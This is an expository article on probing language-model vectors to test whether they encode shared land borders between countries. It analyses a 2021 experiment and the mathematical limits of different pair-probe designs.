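# Whether Language Models Encode Shared Borders and Other Relations Between Places, and How to Test It

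## What it means for a model to encode a border

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The network represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and for about a decade researchers have studied which facts about the world they can recover from those numbers. Geography is convenient to test because anyone can look up the right answers on a map. Most of this work concerns single places, such as the latitude of a city or the population of a country. A smaller part concerns pairs of places, including the question of whether researchers can tell from the vectors for two countries that the countries share a land border. The answer depends partly on the model and partly on the meaning of "encode", since people use that word for several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

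### From a name to a vector

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. In Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B and 12 in the smaller version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, write out what a layer does in matrix form. For a single token with vector h, and leaving out normalisation, it comes to two steps:

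h′ = h + attention(h, vectors of the tokens in view)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention is a weighted sum over the tokens in view, with larger weights on those that match the current token by a learned measure. This is how the vector for "France" picks up information from the words around it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both steps add to the token's vector, so the vector for "France" changes from layer to layer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) calls this enrichment. In its example, the early layers add to the vector for "Miles Davis" the facts that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. By about halfway through the layers, the vector holds what the model needs to complete a sentence about him. "The vector for France" is therefore shorthand for many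 vectors, which differ by layer and by sentence.

A test on pairs of countries needs one vector per country, but many names, such as "Bosnia and Herzegovina", take up more than one token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of a model called Pythia split 97% of the names in a set of places and historical figures, with a median of three tokens per name. One option is to keep only the vector of the last token, which in a model that reads from left to right is the only one that can reflect the whole name. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses this vector at every layer. The other option is to average. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), which contains the main experiment on borders, puts each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X", then averages over the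 tokens of the name and over the last four layers.

These choices can change the results. At the very bottom of the model, the last token's vector represents only a fragment of the name, because attention has not yet combined the name's tokens. The text before the name can also matter. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for a place's coordinates before giving its name made little or no difference to how well they could read its location, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the reading clearly worse.

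Static embeddings are an older kind of vector that doesn't come from a model's layers. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Word2Vec and GloVe are the best-known collections. As Barenholtz points out, "sharp" has the same static vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A variant called Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so Georgia the country and Georgia the state have different vectors. Static embeddings are useful for comparison because they show how much word association can capture without any computation over the sentence.

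### Reading a vector with a probe

The 4,096 numbers have no labels, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from them. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original model f turns an input x into a representation f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. Researchers keep the original model frozen, fit the probe on some examples with known answers, and score it on the rest.

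The simplest probe for a yes-or-no property is a linear classifier:

p(yes) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the representation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds the products and b, and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known answers. To test whether a model's vectors encode "is an island", for instance, a researcher could fit w and b on a few dozen countries and check whether the same values classify the others correctly.

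*Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe can predict a number instead of a class. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from a model's vectors. With vectors from Llama-2-70B, the regression explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places that were not used to fit it.

The probe is kept simple because a complicated enough one can extract almost any information from almost any input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, though only a very elaborate decoder could extract it. If a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, the result depends more on what is in the vector and less on the probe's own computation.

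A probe for borders takes two representations, h_A and h_B, and gives one answer for the pair. Researchers can combine the two vectors in several ways, some of which make the probe unable to capture certain relations, however it is trained.

### Facts about one country and facts about two

Latitude, population and being an island are attributes, or facts about one place. Sharing a border, being near and being north of are relations, which hold between two places. These relations differ in whether the order of the two names matters and in which facts determine whether the relation holds.

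| Relation | Symmetric? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A is north of B | No; if it holds one way, it fails the other way | The two latitudes |
| A is near B | Yes | The two locations, plus a cut-off distance |
| A lies within B | No | The two outlines |
| A shares a border with B | Yes | Whether the two outlines meet along a line on land |

Deciding whether two places are near each other requires a cut-off distance, but deciding whether they share a border does not. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026), which uses test questions about 506 electoral wards in British cities, counts two wards as close if they lie within 47.76 km of each other. For its American data, the cut-off is about 1,637 km. The difference between sharing a border and being "north of" another place matters more for testing. Anyone with a list of places and their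 latitudes can work out which of any two is farther north by comparing their entries, but a similar list of one attribute per place need not determine which places share a border.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are all small, lie on the same coast, were Soviet republics and joined the European Union on the same day. Latvia borders Lithuania, but Estonia does not, and a table of the countries' sizes, populations, histories and coastlines would not be enough to work that out. Coordinates help, since Latvia lies in the middle, but the location of a country's centre is a poor guide to its borders. Norway borders Russia, whose centre is thousands of kilometres away in Siberia, while Belgium and Denmark share no border even though their centres are much closer together.

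"Separate facts" here means facts about one country that do not name the other. This excludes "borders Lithuania", which is grammatically a fact about Latvia and which a model could store in Latvia's vector as an entry in a list of neighbours. A probe could then recover the border from the two vectors, but only if it could match an entry in one to the country the other represents.

Much of the literature on "relations" in language models deals with something closer to attributes. Hernandez and colleagues write facts as triplets (subject, relation, object), such as (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy), and look for a linear map from the subject's vector to the object. This suits relations that give each subject one object. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every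 other relation, and concluded that the maps mostly extract broad properties of the subject. For example, finding the country of a capital city and finding the country of a dish both amount to finding which country the subject belongs to. The theory in Ravfogel and colleagues likewise gives every subject exactly one answer per relation. Borders don't work this way, since a country can have several neighbours, as Latvia does with four, or none, as with Iceland. These results make it plausible that vectors carry geographic attributes in an accessible form, but leave mostly open whether they encode borders.

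### Readable, stated, used

The claim that a model encodes the border between Latvia and Lithuania can mean three things. It can mean that the border is readable, so that a probe that never saw this pair in training can detect the border from the model's vectors for the two countries. It can mean that the model can state that the countries share a border when asked in plain words. Or it can mean that the model uses the border, so that its internal representation of the border affects its later computation, for instance when it continues a story about a train heading south from Riga.

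Baker and colleagues make a related distinction for both brains and machines. They separate states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. They place linear decoding in the second group, since it shows that the information is available for use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the distinction with a street map of Toronto. The map carries the layout of the city however it is used, but someone who can only soak up spilled milk with it is not exploiting that information.

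Each of the three can hold without another. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear probe to judge from the model's internal vectors whether an answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries, so the answer was readable without being stated. Such an extreme gap is less likely with a yes-or-no question about a border, because either answer will turn up in enough samples, but a model could still answer "no" more often while a probe of its vectors indicates "yes".

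A model can also answer questions about a relation correctly when a linear map captures that relation poorly. Hernandez and colleagues found a good linear map for 48% of the 47 relations they tried. For some of the others, such as the chief executive of a company, the model's answers were correct but the linear map reproduced them poorly. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a different probe and finds that relational properties are largely linear, grammatical tense most of all, so the size of this gap may depend on the method. Borders give another reason to expect a gap, because a model given the question "Does Latvia border Lithuania?" can work out the answer from the two names together, while vectors taken from separate sentences about each country may not contain that answer.

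A border can be readable from a model's vectors, or stated by the model, without the model using it for other tasks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy added a property to their data as random noise, irrelevant to the task the model was learning, and a probe could still read it from the model's vectors well above chance. The border between Latvia and Lithuania could likewise be present in a model's vectors but unused. A model might also recite "Latvia borders Lithuania" from a memorised sentence, then plan a train journey as though the two countries did not touch. To establish that a model uses the border, someone has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

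### Why text carries borders, and what else it carries

A model trained only on text has no maps to learn from, so any information it has about borders must come from that text. Some text states a border outright. *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning* (2025) pairs everyday descriptions with formal spatial relations, and matches "Glendora is bordered by Azusa" (two Californian cities) to the relation "touches". More often the evidence is indirect. For example, France and Spain appear together in the Treaty of the Pyrenees, in news about mountain crossings, and in writing about the Basque Country, which lies in both countries. Liétard and colleagues conjecture that a model can build a rough map from many thousands of such joint mentions, and give the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö as an example.

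Many texts mention Denmark and Sweden together because of the bridge between them, but the two countries have no land border. A border is only one reason places are mentioned together; others include trade, war, football and shared languages. The words used around a place's name also hint at its region. Barenholtz found that the static vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors of western places are closer to those of American university names. For individual words, the correlation between a place's similarity to the word and its coordinates reached 0.45, though none of the words specifies a coordinate.

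A probe's success is hard to interpret because the probe can use any information that helps it predict the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem about their own result. If a model's vectors recorded only which country each place belongs to, a linear probe could learn each country's average latitude from the labels in its training data and predict latitudes well, even though the model held no map. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. The predictions got worse but stayed well above chance, which they call weak evidence that the model encodes more than country membership. Barenholtz is more doubtful. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles explained 79% of the variance in coordinates, against about 89% for Llama-2-7B on the same places, and most of the larger model's advantage over averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country.

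It also helps to check which label a probe predicts. Radouane and colleagues report probes that identify whether a question is about direction, distance or borders with more than 99.9% accuracy for several models. These probes don't predict whether the two wards in a border question touch, and one of the same models, Qwen3-4B, answered only 56% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

The 2021 border experiment is open to doubts of this sort, since static Word2Vec vectors did about as well there as the newer models' vectors, and a probe can rule out many pairs by recognising islands, without comparing the two places. A probe could also rely on region. If the vectors record that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are all Baltic, a probe that answers yes whenever two countries are in the same region will be right about Latvia and Lithuania but wrong about Estonia and Lithuania, which do not share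 a border. Its score will depend on how many non-bordering pairs from the same region the test includes.

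## The 2021 border-probing experiment

Liétard and colleagues presented their study at a workshop on the analysis of neural networks in November 2021. They mainly wanted to know whether the overall arrangement of a model's vectors matches a map, so that someone who knew where Paris and Berlin lie among the vectors could find Rome. Most earlier probes had tested what Liétard and colleagues call local relations, such as whether a given person is a writer. They also count sharing a border as a local relation, and included it only for comparison with their main task, predicting latitude and longitude, so the border test takes up only a few short paragraphs and one small table.

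### From country names to a score

The vectors came from six sources. Five are networks from 2018 and 2019: OpenAI's GPT-2, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained with a revised procedure. The smaller BERT and RoBERTa have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger ones have 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The sixth is Word2Vec, which has static vectors of 300 numbers. All six are now outdated. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, the largest has 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest model they probed in 2023 had about 200 times as many.

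The country data cover 249 names. The United Nations has 193 members, so the list must include many dependencies and other territories. Liétard and colleagues put each name into three sentences, "He lives in X", "She moved to X" and "I come from X", and averaged the model's vectors for the name over its tokens and the last four layers. These sentences reveal almost nothing about the country, so any information about Chad in its vector must come from the model's training.

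The averaging may have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only a name's last token can reflect the whole name, but every token counts equally in the average. BERT and RoBERTa avoid this problem because they process text in both directions.

The border probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which in its usual form computes

p(border) = σ(v · φ(Wx + b) + c)

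Here x is the input made from the two vectors, and W and b turn it into 100 numbers. The nonlinear function φ transforms each of those numbers (for instance, by setting negative ones to zero). Then v and c combine the results into one score, which σ converts into a probability. This probe is more flexible than a linear classifier because φ lets the effect of one input number depend on the others.

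Liétard and colleagues fitted the probe on a random 80% of the data and scored it on the other 20%. As a control, they shuffled the labels, so that Iceland and Peru might be labelled neighbours, and trained the probe again. They did this ten times and averaged the accuracy. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus this average. The control is easy to beat because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new pairs.

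### The border scores

The table gives the full border results. Its last column comes from the coordinate task and shows how far, on average, a probe with the same 100-unit design missed each country's centre.

| Vectors | Border accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Mean coordinate error for countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.849 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 3,738 km |
| BERT | 0.856 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 4,950 km |
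| BERT-large | 0.873 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 3,603 km |
| GPT-2 | 0.808 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 5,111 km |
| RoBERTa | 0.817 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 5,522 km |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.843 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 4,764 km |

The probe's accuracy is above 0.8 with every set of vectors. Word2Vec, the oldest and simplest, comes third, ahead of GPT-2 and both versions of RoBERTa. The larger version beats the smaller one by 1.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.6 for RoBERTa.

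Interpreting the score of 0.85 requires knowing what proportion of the pairs were neighbours. Liétard and colleagues don't give this proportion, but it can be estimated from the control scores. The 249 names make 30,876 possible pairs, and only about 300 of those share a land border. If the data had contained every pair, about 99% of the labels would have been "no", both before and after shuffling, and a control probe could have scored 0.99 by always predicting "no". The control scores are close to 0.5, which suggests that the data held roughly equal numbers of neighbours and non-neighbours. The split may still have been somewhat uneven. If a share q of the labels is "yes", and a probe guesses "yes" at random with probability q, its expected accuracy is q² + (1 − q)², which is at most 0.52 for any q between 0.4 and 0.6.

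If there is one non-bordering pair for every border, as inferred above, the dataset would have about 600 pairs, with about 120 in the test set. The gap between Word2Vec and BERT-large would then be three pairs. Random selection of test pairs would give each accuracy a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the table is poor evidence for any ranking of the six models, although all of them score far above 0.5.

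Word2Vec's strong score may also reflect how much text it was trained on. BERT's training text was about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The Word2Vec vectors came from Google News articles, which Liétard and colleagues put at 150 billion words and Barenholtz at about 100 billion. Word2Vec therefore had at least thirty times as much text, much of it presumably about countries and their dealings with each other. Its score shows that word association in a large enough collection can support about 85% accuracy on this test. But BERT and Word2Vec differ in both the amount of training text and the kind of model, so comparing their scores doesn't show whether computation over a sentence adds anything.

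### Coordinates from the same vectors

On the main task, the same country vectors did much worse. The best result was an average miss of 3,603 km, a little more than the distance from Madrid to Moscow. Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by 8,578 to 9,275 km. Liétard and colleagues summarise such comparisons as an error reduction:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

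For BERT-large this is 1 − 3,603/8,578, or 0.58, so the probe removed more than half of the error. BERT-large scored highest of the six on countries, followed by Word2Vec at 0.57. The researchers preferred a linear probe because it tests directly whether the vectors are laid out like a map, but its lowest error on countries was 4,379 km.

Cities gave somewhat better results, perhaps because there were 3,527 of them to learn from. Word2Vec had the smallest error, at 2,612 km, followed by BERT-large at 3,077 km. Liétard and colleagues describe the predictions as fairly accurate about the continent but not precise.

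Vectors that misplace a country by thousands of kilometres may still support 87% accuracy on borders because the border test needed little more than the continent. If the non-bordering pairs were random, most of them joined countries in different parts of the world, and a probe could reject those without a detailed map. The table loosely fits this explanation, since BERT-large comes first on both tasks and GPT-2 and the smaller RoBERTa take the bottom two places on both, but six sets of vectors are too few to settle it. The vectors may also hold some information about neighbours that a coordinate probe misses, since that probe has to learn where every country lies on the globe from about 200 examples, while a border probe only has to relate two countries to each other.

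Liétard and colleagues also compared vectors directly, without a probe, using cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum). For Word2Vec, the average similarity was 0.51 for two cities in the same country and 0.24 for two cities in different countries. For GPT-2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. Almost all of GPT-2's city vectors point in much the same direction, so their raw similarity is a poor guide to geography. If its country vectors are also this similar, the probe reached 0.808 on borders mostly by learning from the labels the few directions in which those vectors differ usefully.

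### Two readings of the result

In their results section, Liétard and colleagues write that border accuracies above 80% show "the insufficiency of probing only for local relations". A researcher who tested only borders would have thought that all six sets of vectors held a good deal of geography, and would have missed the errors of thousands of kilometres. In their discussion, they write that the same scores show that information about borders is "embedded" in the models' representations, and they suggest that the models learn countries' approximate positions and neighbourhoods during training.

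The two conclusions are compatible, since a model could encode which countries touch without encoding a map. The first requires only that every model score high, whatever the reason. The second is harder to support because the scores have to come from the borders themselves rather than from something that tends to go with them, such as being in the same region. A comparison with shuffled labels can't establish that. Liétard and colleagues remarked that a country with no land borders must be an island, which suggests one such alternative, but they did not test how well a probe could do with that fact alone.

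### What the paper leaves unreported

Several details that would help to decide between these explanations are missing from the paper:

- **Non-bordering pairs.** Liétard and colleagues don't report how they chose them. A random draw produces mostly pairs like Fiji and Poland, which are much easier to reject than Estonia and Lithuania.
- **The joining rule.** They write that the probe receives "the pair of representations", which could mean the two vectors laid end to end, their difference or some other combination. If they laid the vectors end to end, the probe for the smaller BERT had more than 150,000 adjustable weights, and perhaps 480 training pairs to fit them on.
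- **Countries on both sides of the split.** With about 600 pairs, each name would appear in about five of them on average, so a random split of pairs would put most countries in both the training and the test data. China has 14 land neighbours, and a probe could learn from the training pairs that "yes" is usually a safe answer for China.
- **Single-country baselines.** They compare the probe with shuffled labels but not with a predictor that uses each country's region, island status or neighbour count.

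They also name no source for the border labels, though they name one for the cities and one for the populations, and they do not explain how they combined the three sentences. If each sentence produced its own example, France and Spain could have appeared in the training data with "He lives in X" and in the test data with "I come from X", and the probe would have been scored partly on pairs it had already seen. Averaging the three vectors first would have avoided this.

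These gaps don't show that the result is wrong, but depending on how the researchers filled them, an accuracy of 0.85 could mean that the vectors encode a good deal about borders or almost nothing beyond continents and islands.

### What later studies have repeated

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have trained a probe on pairs of country vectors with border labels, so newer models have no comparable published score. Several researchers knew of the border task but followed up only on the coordinate task. Gurnee and Tegmark mention the border task, and suggest that Liétard and colleagues found only "limited" geographic information because their models were small. Barenholtz calls the 2021 study the closest precedent for comparing language models with static vectors, but did not run a border test either.

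The coordinate studies support the suggestion that model size matters. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) fitted linear probes to models of many sizes, including the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, and found that accuracy rose with size. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023) used the 2021 list of 3,527 cities but asked the models for coordinates directly. With one prompt wording, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA missed by 386 km on average, against 2,612 km for the 2021 Word2Vec probe, but it gave usable coordinates for only 31% of the cities. Another wording raised that share to 89% and the average error to 864 km, still about a third of the 2021 figure.

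Work on pairs in newer models has not yet tested national borders. In the wards study, Radouane and colleagues ask models about borders, but their probe identifies the type of question. In *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, a classifier takes two vectors and predicts whether two shapes touch, but the vectors represent shapes written as coordinates, so the input already contains the answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the vectors of 75 countries in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The vectors of two countries in the same world region were on average 0.72 to 0.81 times as far apart as those of two countries in different regions. This suggests that a border probe on newer models could still use region, though the comparison uses no border labels.

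The closest study to a repeat of the 2021 experiment uses invented geography. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a grid and gave Qwen3 models a list of the fruits met on a random walk from square to square. Their probe maps each fruit's vector to a point in a space of two to four dimensions, depending on the grid, and predicts that two fruits are adjacent if their points are close. It separated adjacent from non-adjacent fruits clearly better than a probe given random numbers, which did no better than chance. Adjacency can therefore be read from a newer model's vectors. But the model learned these adjacencies from the prompt, whereas a border probe on country names tests what a model retained from training.

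## How a probe combines two country vectors

Liétard and colleagues trained their border probe on pairs of country vectors but did not report how they combined the two vectors in each pair. This matters because some ways of combining them cannot represent borders, whatever the vectors contain, while others are so flexible that a probe can fit any map, even an invented one.

### Six ways to score a pair

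In the table, u and v are the vectors for two countries, each with d numbers. Each rule combines them into one score, and the probe predicts a border when the score is above zero. The last two columns show how many adjustable weights each rule has for the smaller BERT, where d is 768, and for Llama-2-7B, where d is 4,096.

| Joining rule | Score | Same score in either order? | Weights, d = 768 | Weights, d = 4,096 |
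|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, linear probe | a·u + b·v + c | Only if a = b | 1,537 | 8,193 |
| Difference, linear probe | w·(u − v) + c | No | 769 | 4,097 |
| Elementwise product | Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ + c | Yes | 769 | 4,097 |
| Bilinear form | uᵀMv + c | Only if M is symmetric | 589,825 | 16,777,217 |
| Learned distance, rank 64 | c − ‖Bu − Bv‖² | Yes | 49,153 | 262,145 |
| Neural network, 100 hidden units | z·φ(W[u; v] + b) + c | Not guaranteed | 153,801 | 819,401 |

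Concatenation joins the two vectors end to end as [u; v], so a linear probe has one weight for every number in each vector. The elementwise product multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v, then adds up the weighted results. The bilinear form also multiplies numbers in different positions, such as the first number in u and the ninth in v, and M holds one weight for every such combination. In the learned distance, B is a grid of weights that reduces each vector to 64 numbers, and the score falls as the two shortened vectors move apart. The figure of 64 comes from *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which uses the same method to measure distances between the words of a sentence.

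The world has only about 300 land borders to use as positive examples, fewer than the number of weights in even the smallest of these probes. A probe with more weights than examples can often fit its training labels without finding a rule that holds for other pairs. Because bordering is symmetric, researchers can reduce this problem a little by averaging the scores for "France, Spain" and "Spain, France", or by requiring M to be symmetric, which roughly halves the number of free weights in the bilinear form.

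### Why a linear probe on concatenated vectors fails

The linear score for concatenated vectors is a term for the first country plus a term for the second. Write f(A) for a·u and g(B) for b·v. Then

s(A, B) = f(A) + g(B) + c

and for any four countries the scores satisfy an identity such as this one:

s(France, Spain) + s(Kenya, Uganda) = s(France, Uganda) + s(Kenya, Spain)

Suppose a probe scores each pair of countries as f(first country) + g(second country) + c. The scores for (France, Spain) and (Kenya, Uganda) then have the same sum as the scores for (France, Uganda) and (Kenya, Spain), because both sums equal f(France) + f(Kenya) + g(Spain) + g(Uganda) + 2c. France borders Spain and Kenya borders Uganda, so a correct probe would give both of the first two pairs a positive score. Neither of the other two pairs shares a border, so it would score both at zero or less. The first sum would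 then be greater than the second, but the two are always equal, so the probe must get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

The proof holds whatever the vectors contain. Even if France's vector held a complete list of its neighbours, a linear probe on concatenated vectors would fail, because it can't compare the entries in one vector with the identity of the other country. Using a larger language model, a different layer, or neural networks for f and g would not help, as long as each network takes only one country. Moving the cut-off would not help either, because it changes c equally on both sides, and converting the score into a probability would preserve the order of the scores.

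The same probe can test whether A is north of B if a weighted sum can extract latitude from the vectors. In that case, f(A) can be A's latitude and g(B) can be the negative of B's latitude, so their sum is positive exactly when A is farther north.

For borders, an additive probe can only rank countries by how readily it accepts them as neighbours. If f(France) is larger than f(Kenya), then whenever the probe accepts a country such as Uganda as a neighbour of Kenya, it also accepts that country as a neighbour of France. Real neighbour lists don't nest in this way, but the probe can still be right about many pairs by giving China a high term and Iceland a low one. In the four-country example, it can reach 75% accuracy without comparing any two countries.

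An additive probe is therefore a useful baseline, because its score measures how well separate facts about each country predict the labels. Suppose an additive probe reaches 80% on a set of test pairs and a probe with a learned distance reaches 85%. The 80% is not evidence that the vectors encode borders, so any evidence that they encode a relation between countries has to come from the five-point difference. The 2021 experiment had no additive baseline, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy came from comparing the two countries.

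### Why subtracting the vectors doesn't help

Subtraction looks like a comparison, but a linear probe on the difference is a special case of the additive probe, with b = −a. It also has a problem of its own with symmetric relations. Swapping the two countries reverses the sign of w·(u − v), so

s(A, B) + s(B, A) = 2c

Both scores should be positive for two neighbours, which requires c to be above zero, and zero or less for two countries that don't touch, which requires c to be zero or less. So no single value of c works for both kinds of pair.

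Always putting the countries in alphabetical order would avoid the conflict, but the four-country argument would still apply, since France–Spain, Kenya–Uganda, France–Uganda and Kenya–Spain are already in that order. Discarding the sign, by squaring each entry of u − v or taking its absolute value before weighting it, solves both problems. The score no longer splits into one term per country, and a small difference counts as small whichever country comes first.

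### Rules that compare the two countries

The elementwise product avoids the additive limit with no more weights than the difference. If one number in each vector is +1 for European countries and −1 for African ones, multiplying the two countries' numbers gives +1 for France and Spain and for Kenya and Uganda, and −1 for the two mixed pairs, so a single weight classifies all four pairs correctly. But this only tests whether the countries are on the same continent, so the probe would also accept Estonia and Lithuania, which do not share a border. Beating an additive probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim about borders.

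The product compares only numbers in matching positions. If the model spreads a fact over many positions, or stores "is Spain" in one direction of the vector and "has Spain as a neighbour" in another, the probe needs the cross terms of the bilinear form. With the right M, uᵀMv can match the "has Spain as a neighbour" direction in France's vector to the "is Spain" direction in Spain's.

The bilinear form has so many weights that it can also match things that aren't there. Suppose the vectors of n countries are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible whenever d is at least n, and even the 300 numbers of Word2Vec exceed the 249 names in the 2021 data. For each country i there is then a vector pᵢ whose product with that country's vector is 1 and with every other country's vector is 0. Let Y be any table of zeros and ones, and set

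M = Σᵢⱼ Yᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼᵀ

The score uᵢᵀMuⱼ now equals Yᵢⱼ for every pair. The fit would be perfect whether Y was the true border map or a random one, so a good score on the pairs used for fitting is not evidence that the vectors encode borders. Even a good score on new pairs needs careful interpretation if both countries were also used in fitting.

### Learned distance and the structural probe

The learned distance has more parameters than the product and fewer than the full bilinear form. Hewitt and Manning (2019) used it to study grammar in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the words that depend on it, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is right next to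 "was" in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance between Bu and Bv match this count for every pair of words in a sentence. They found such matrices for BERT and the earlier network ELMo, but not for simpler baseline vectors.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the method, points out that the distances between words are enough to rebuild the syntax tree, since words at distance one are neighbours in it. A border map is also a network, and the distance between two countries is the fewest borders a traveller must cross to get from one to the other. Every word in a sentence connects to every other, but some countries have no land route between them. No chain of land borders leads from France to Iceland, and one leads to Peru, through Brazil, only if French Guiana is counted as part of France. A border probe can avoid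 this problem by learning only whether the distance falls below a cut-off.

Distance is symmetric, which is a drawback for grammar because it can't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt needed a second probe for that, based on the length of each transformed vector. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds that these distances were not designed to show a link's type as well as its presence. Borders have no direction and come in one type, so neither limitation matters for them.

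A probe that identifies borders by a cut-off distance t needs more than two dimensions. China borders Mongolia, North Korea, Vietnam, Myanmar, Bhutan, Nepal, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan, and no two of those nine border each other. The probe therefore has to place all nine within t of China but more than t from one another. On a flat surface, at most five points can meet that condition, because with six, at least two lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from China and so are no more than t apart. Even if a model had a perfect flat map of the countries' centres, a probe could not read all borders from distances on it. Three dimensions leave enough room for these nine countries, and 64 leave more than enough.

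A distance probe can still use separate facts about each country. Writing A for BᵀB, the squared distance expands to

‖Bu − Bv‖² = uᵀAu + vᵀAv − 2uᵀAv

Only the last term involves both countries. The other two let the probe place a country far from all the others, and so predict "no" for every pair that includes it. An additive baseline is still necessary here.

### Predicting the neighbour's vector

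All the probes so far take two countries and give a yes or no. The alternative is to take one country's vector, predict the vector of its partner, and see which country's vector lies closest to the prediction. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, tried two versions on facts from Freebase, a public database, using 1,000-number Word2Vec vectors. Their linear model adds the average difference over the training pairs:

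predicted partner = u + average of (partner − subject)

Adding the average difference between paired vectors works tolerably for capitals but fails for borders. If the training pairs include each border in both orders, such as "France, Spain" and "Spain, France", the differences cancel and the average is exactly zero. The model then predicts that France's neighbour is France, followed by the countries whose vectors are most similar to France's.

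Gupta and colleagues' nonlinear model passes the subject's vector and a code for the relation through a network with one hidden layer. They scored this model and their linear one by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Across 89 relations involving countries, the nonlinear model averaged 0.18, the linear one 0.08, and a baseline that ignored the subject 0.04. The nonlinear model's scores varied widely, with 0.77 on a country's continent, 0.01 on its disputed territories, and less than 0.1 on about half of the relations. Its mistakes were often near misses, such as giving Quito as the capital of Venezuela.

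Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to relations with several right answers. A model that must produce one vector, but is trained on several targets for the same input, tends to produce their average. With squared error, the prediction that minimises Σₖ ‖p − vₖ‖² is exactly the mean of the vₖ. For the relation between the United States and its states, the mean need not resemble any particular state. For Latvia, the mean would combine Estonia, Lithuania, Russia and Belarus, and the nearest country to it could easily be one that Latvia doesn't border. The evidence for this explanation is moderate. Relations with more answers per input tended to score worse in all seven subject areas, but the rank correlations were only −0.15 to −0.35. Some one-to-one relations, such as a country's former currency, also scored badly, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to wording that static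 vectors don't capture well.

The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues have a different origin. Instead of training a map on many examples, they derive it from the language model itself. For eight subjects they calculate how the model's final vector changes in response to small changes in the subject's vector, and average the results into a matrix W and a constant b:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector and β is a scaling factor, 2.25 for the model GPT-J. In GPT-J, the map led to the same next token as the full model for 88% of capitals, 88% of languages, 92% of largest cities and 58% of currencies. Borders are not among the 47 relations.

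When a country has several neighbours, the resulting problem is less visible here. Hernandez and colleagues compare the map only with the model's top-ranked answer, and note this as a limitation. If GPT-J completes "France shares a border with" with Spain, a map that also leads to Spain counts as a success, even if it contains nothing about Belgium or Germany. They also check only the first token of the answer, which could confuse South Sudan with South Africa. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, had the same problem with universities, where the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

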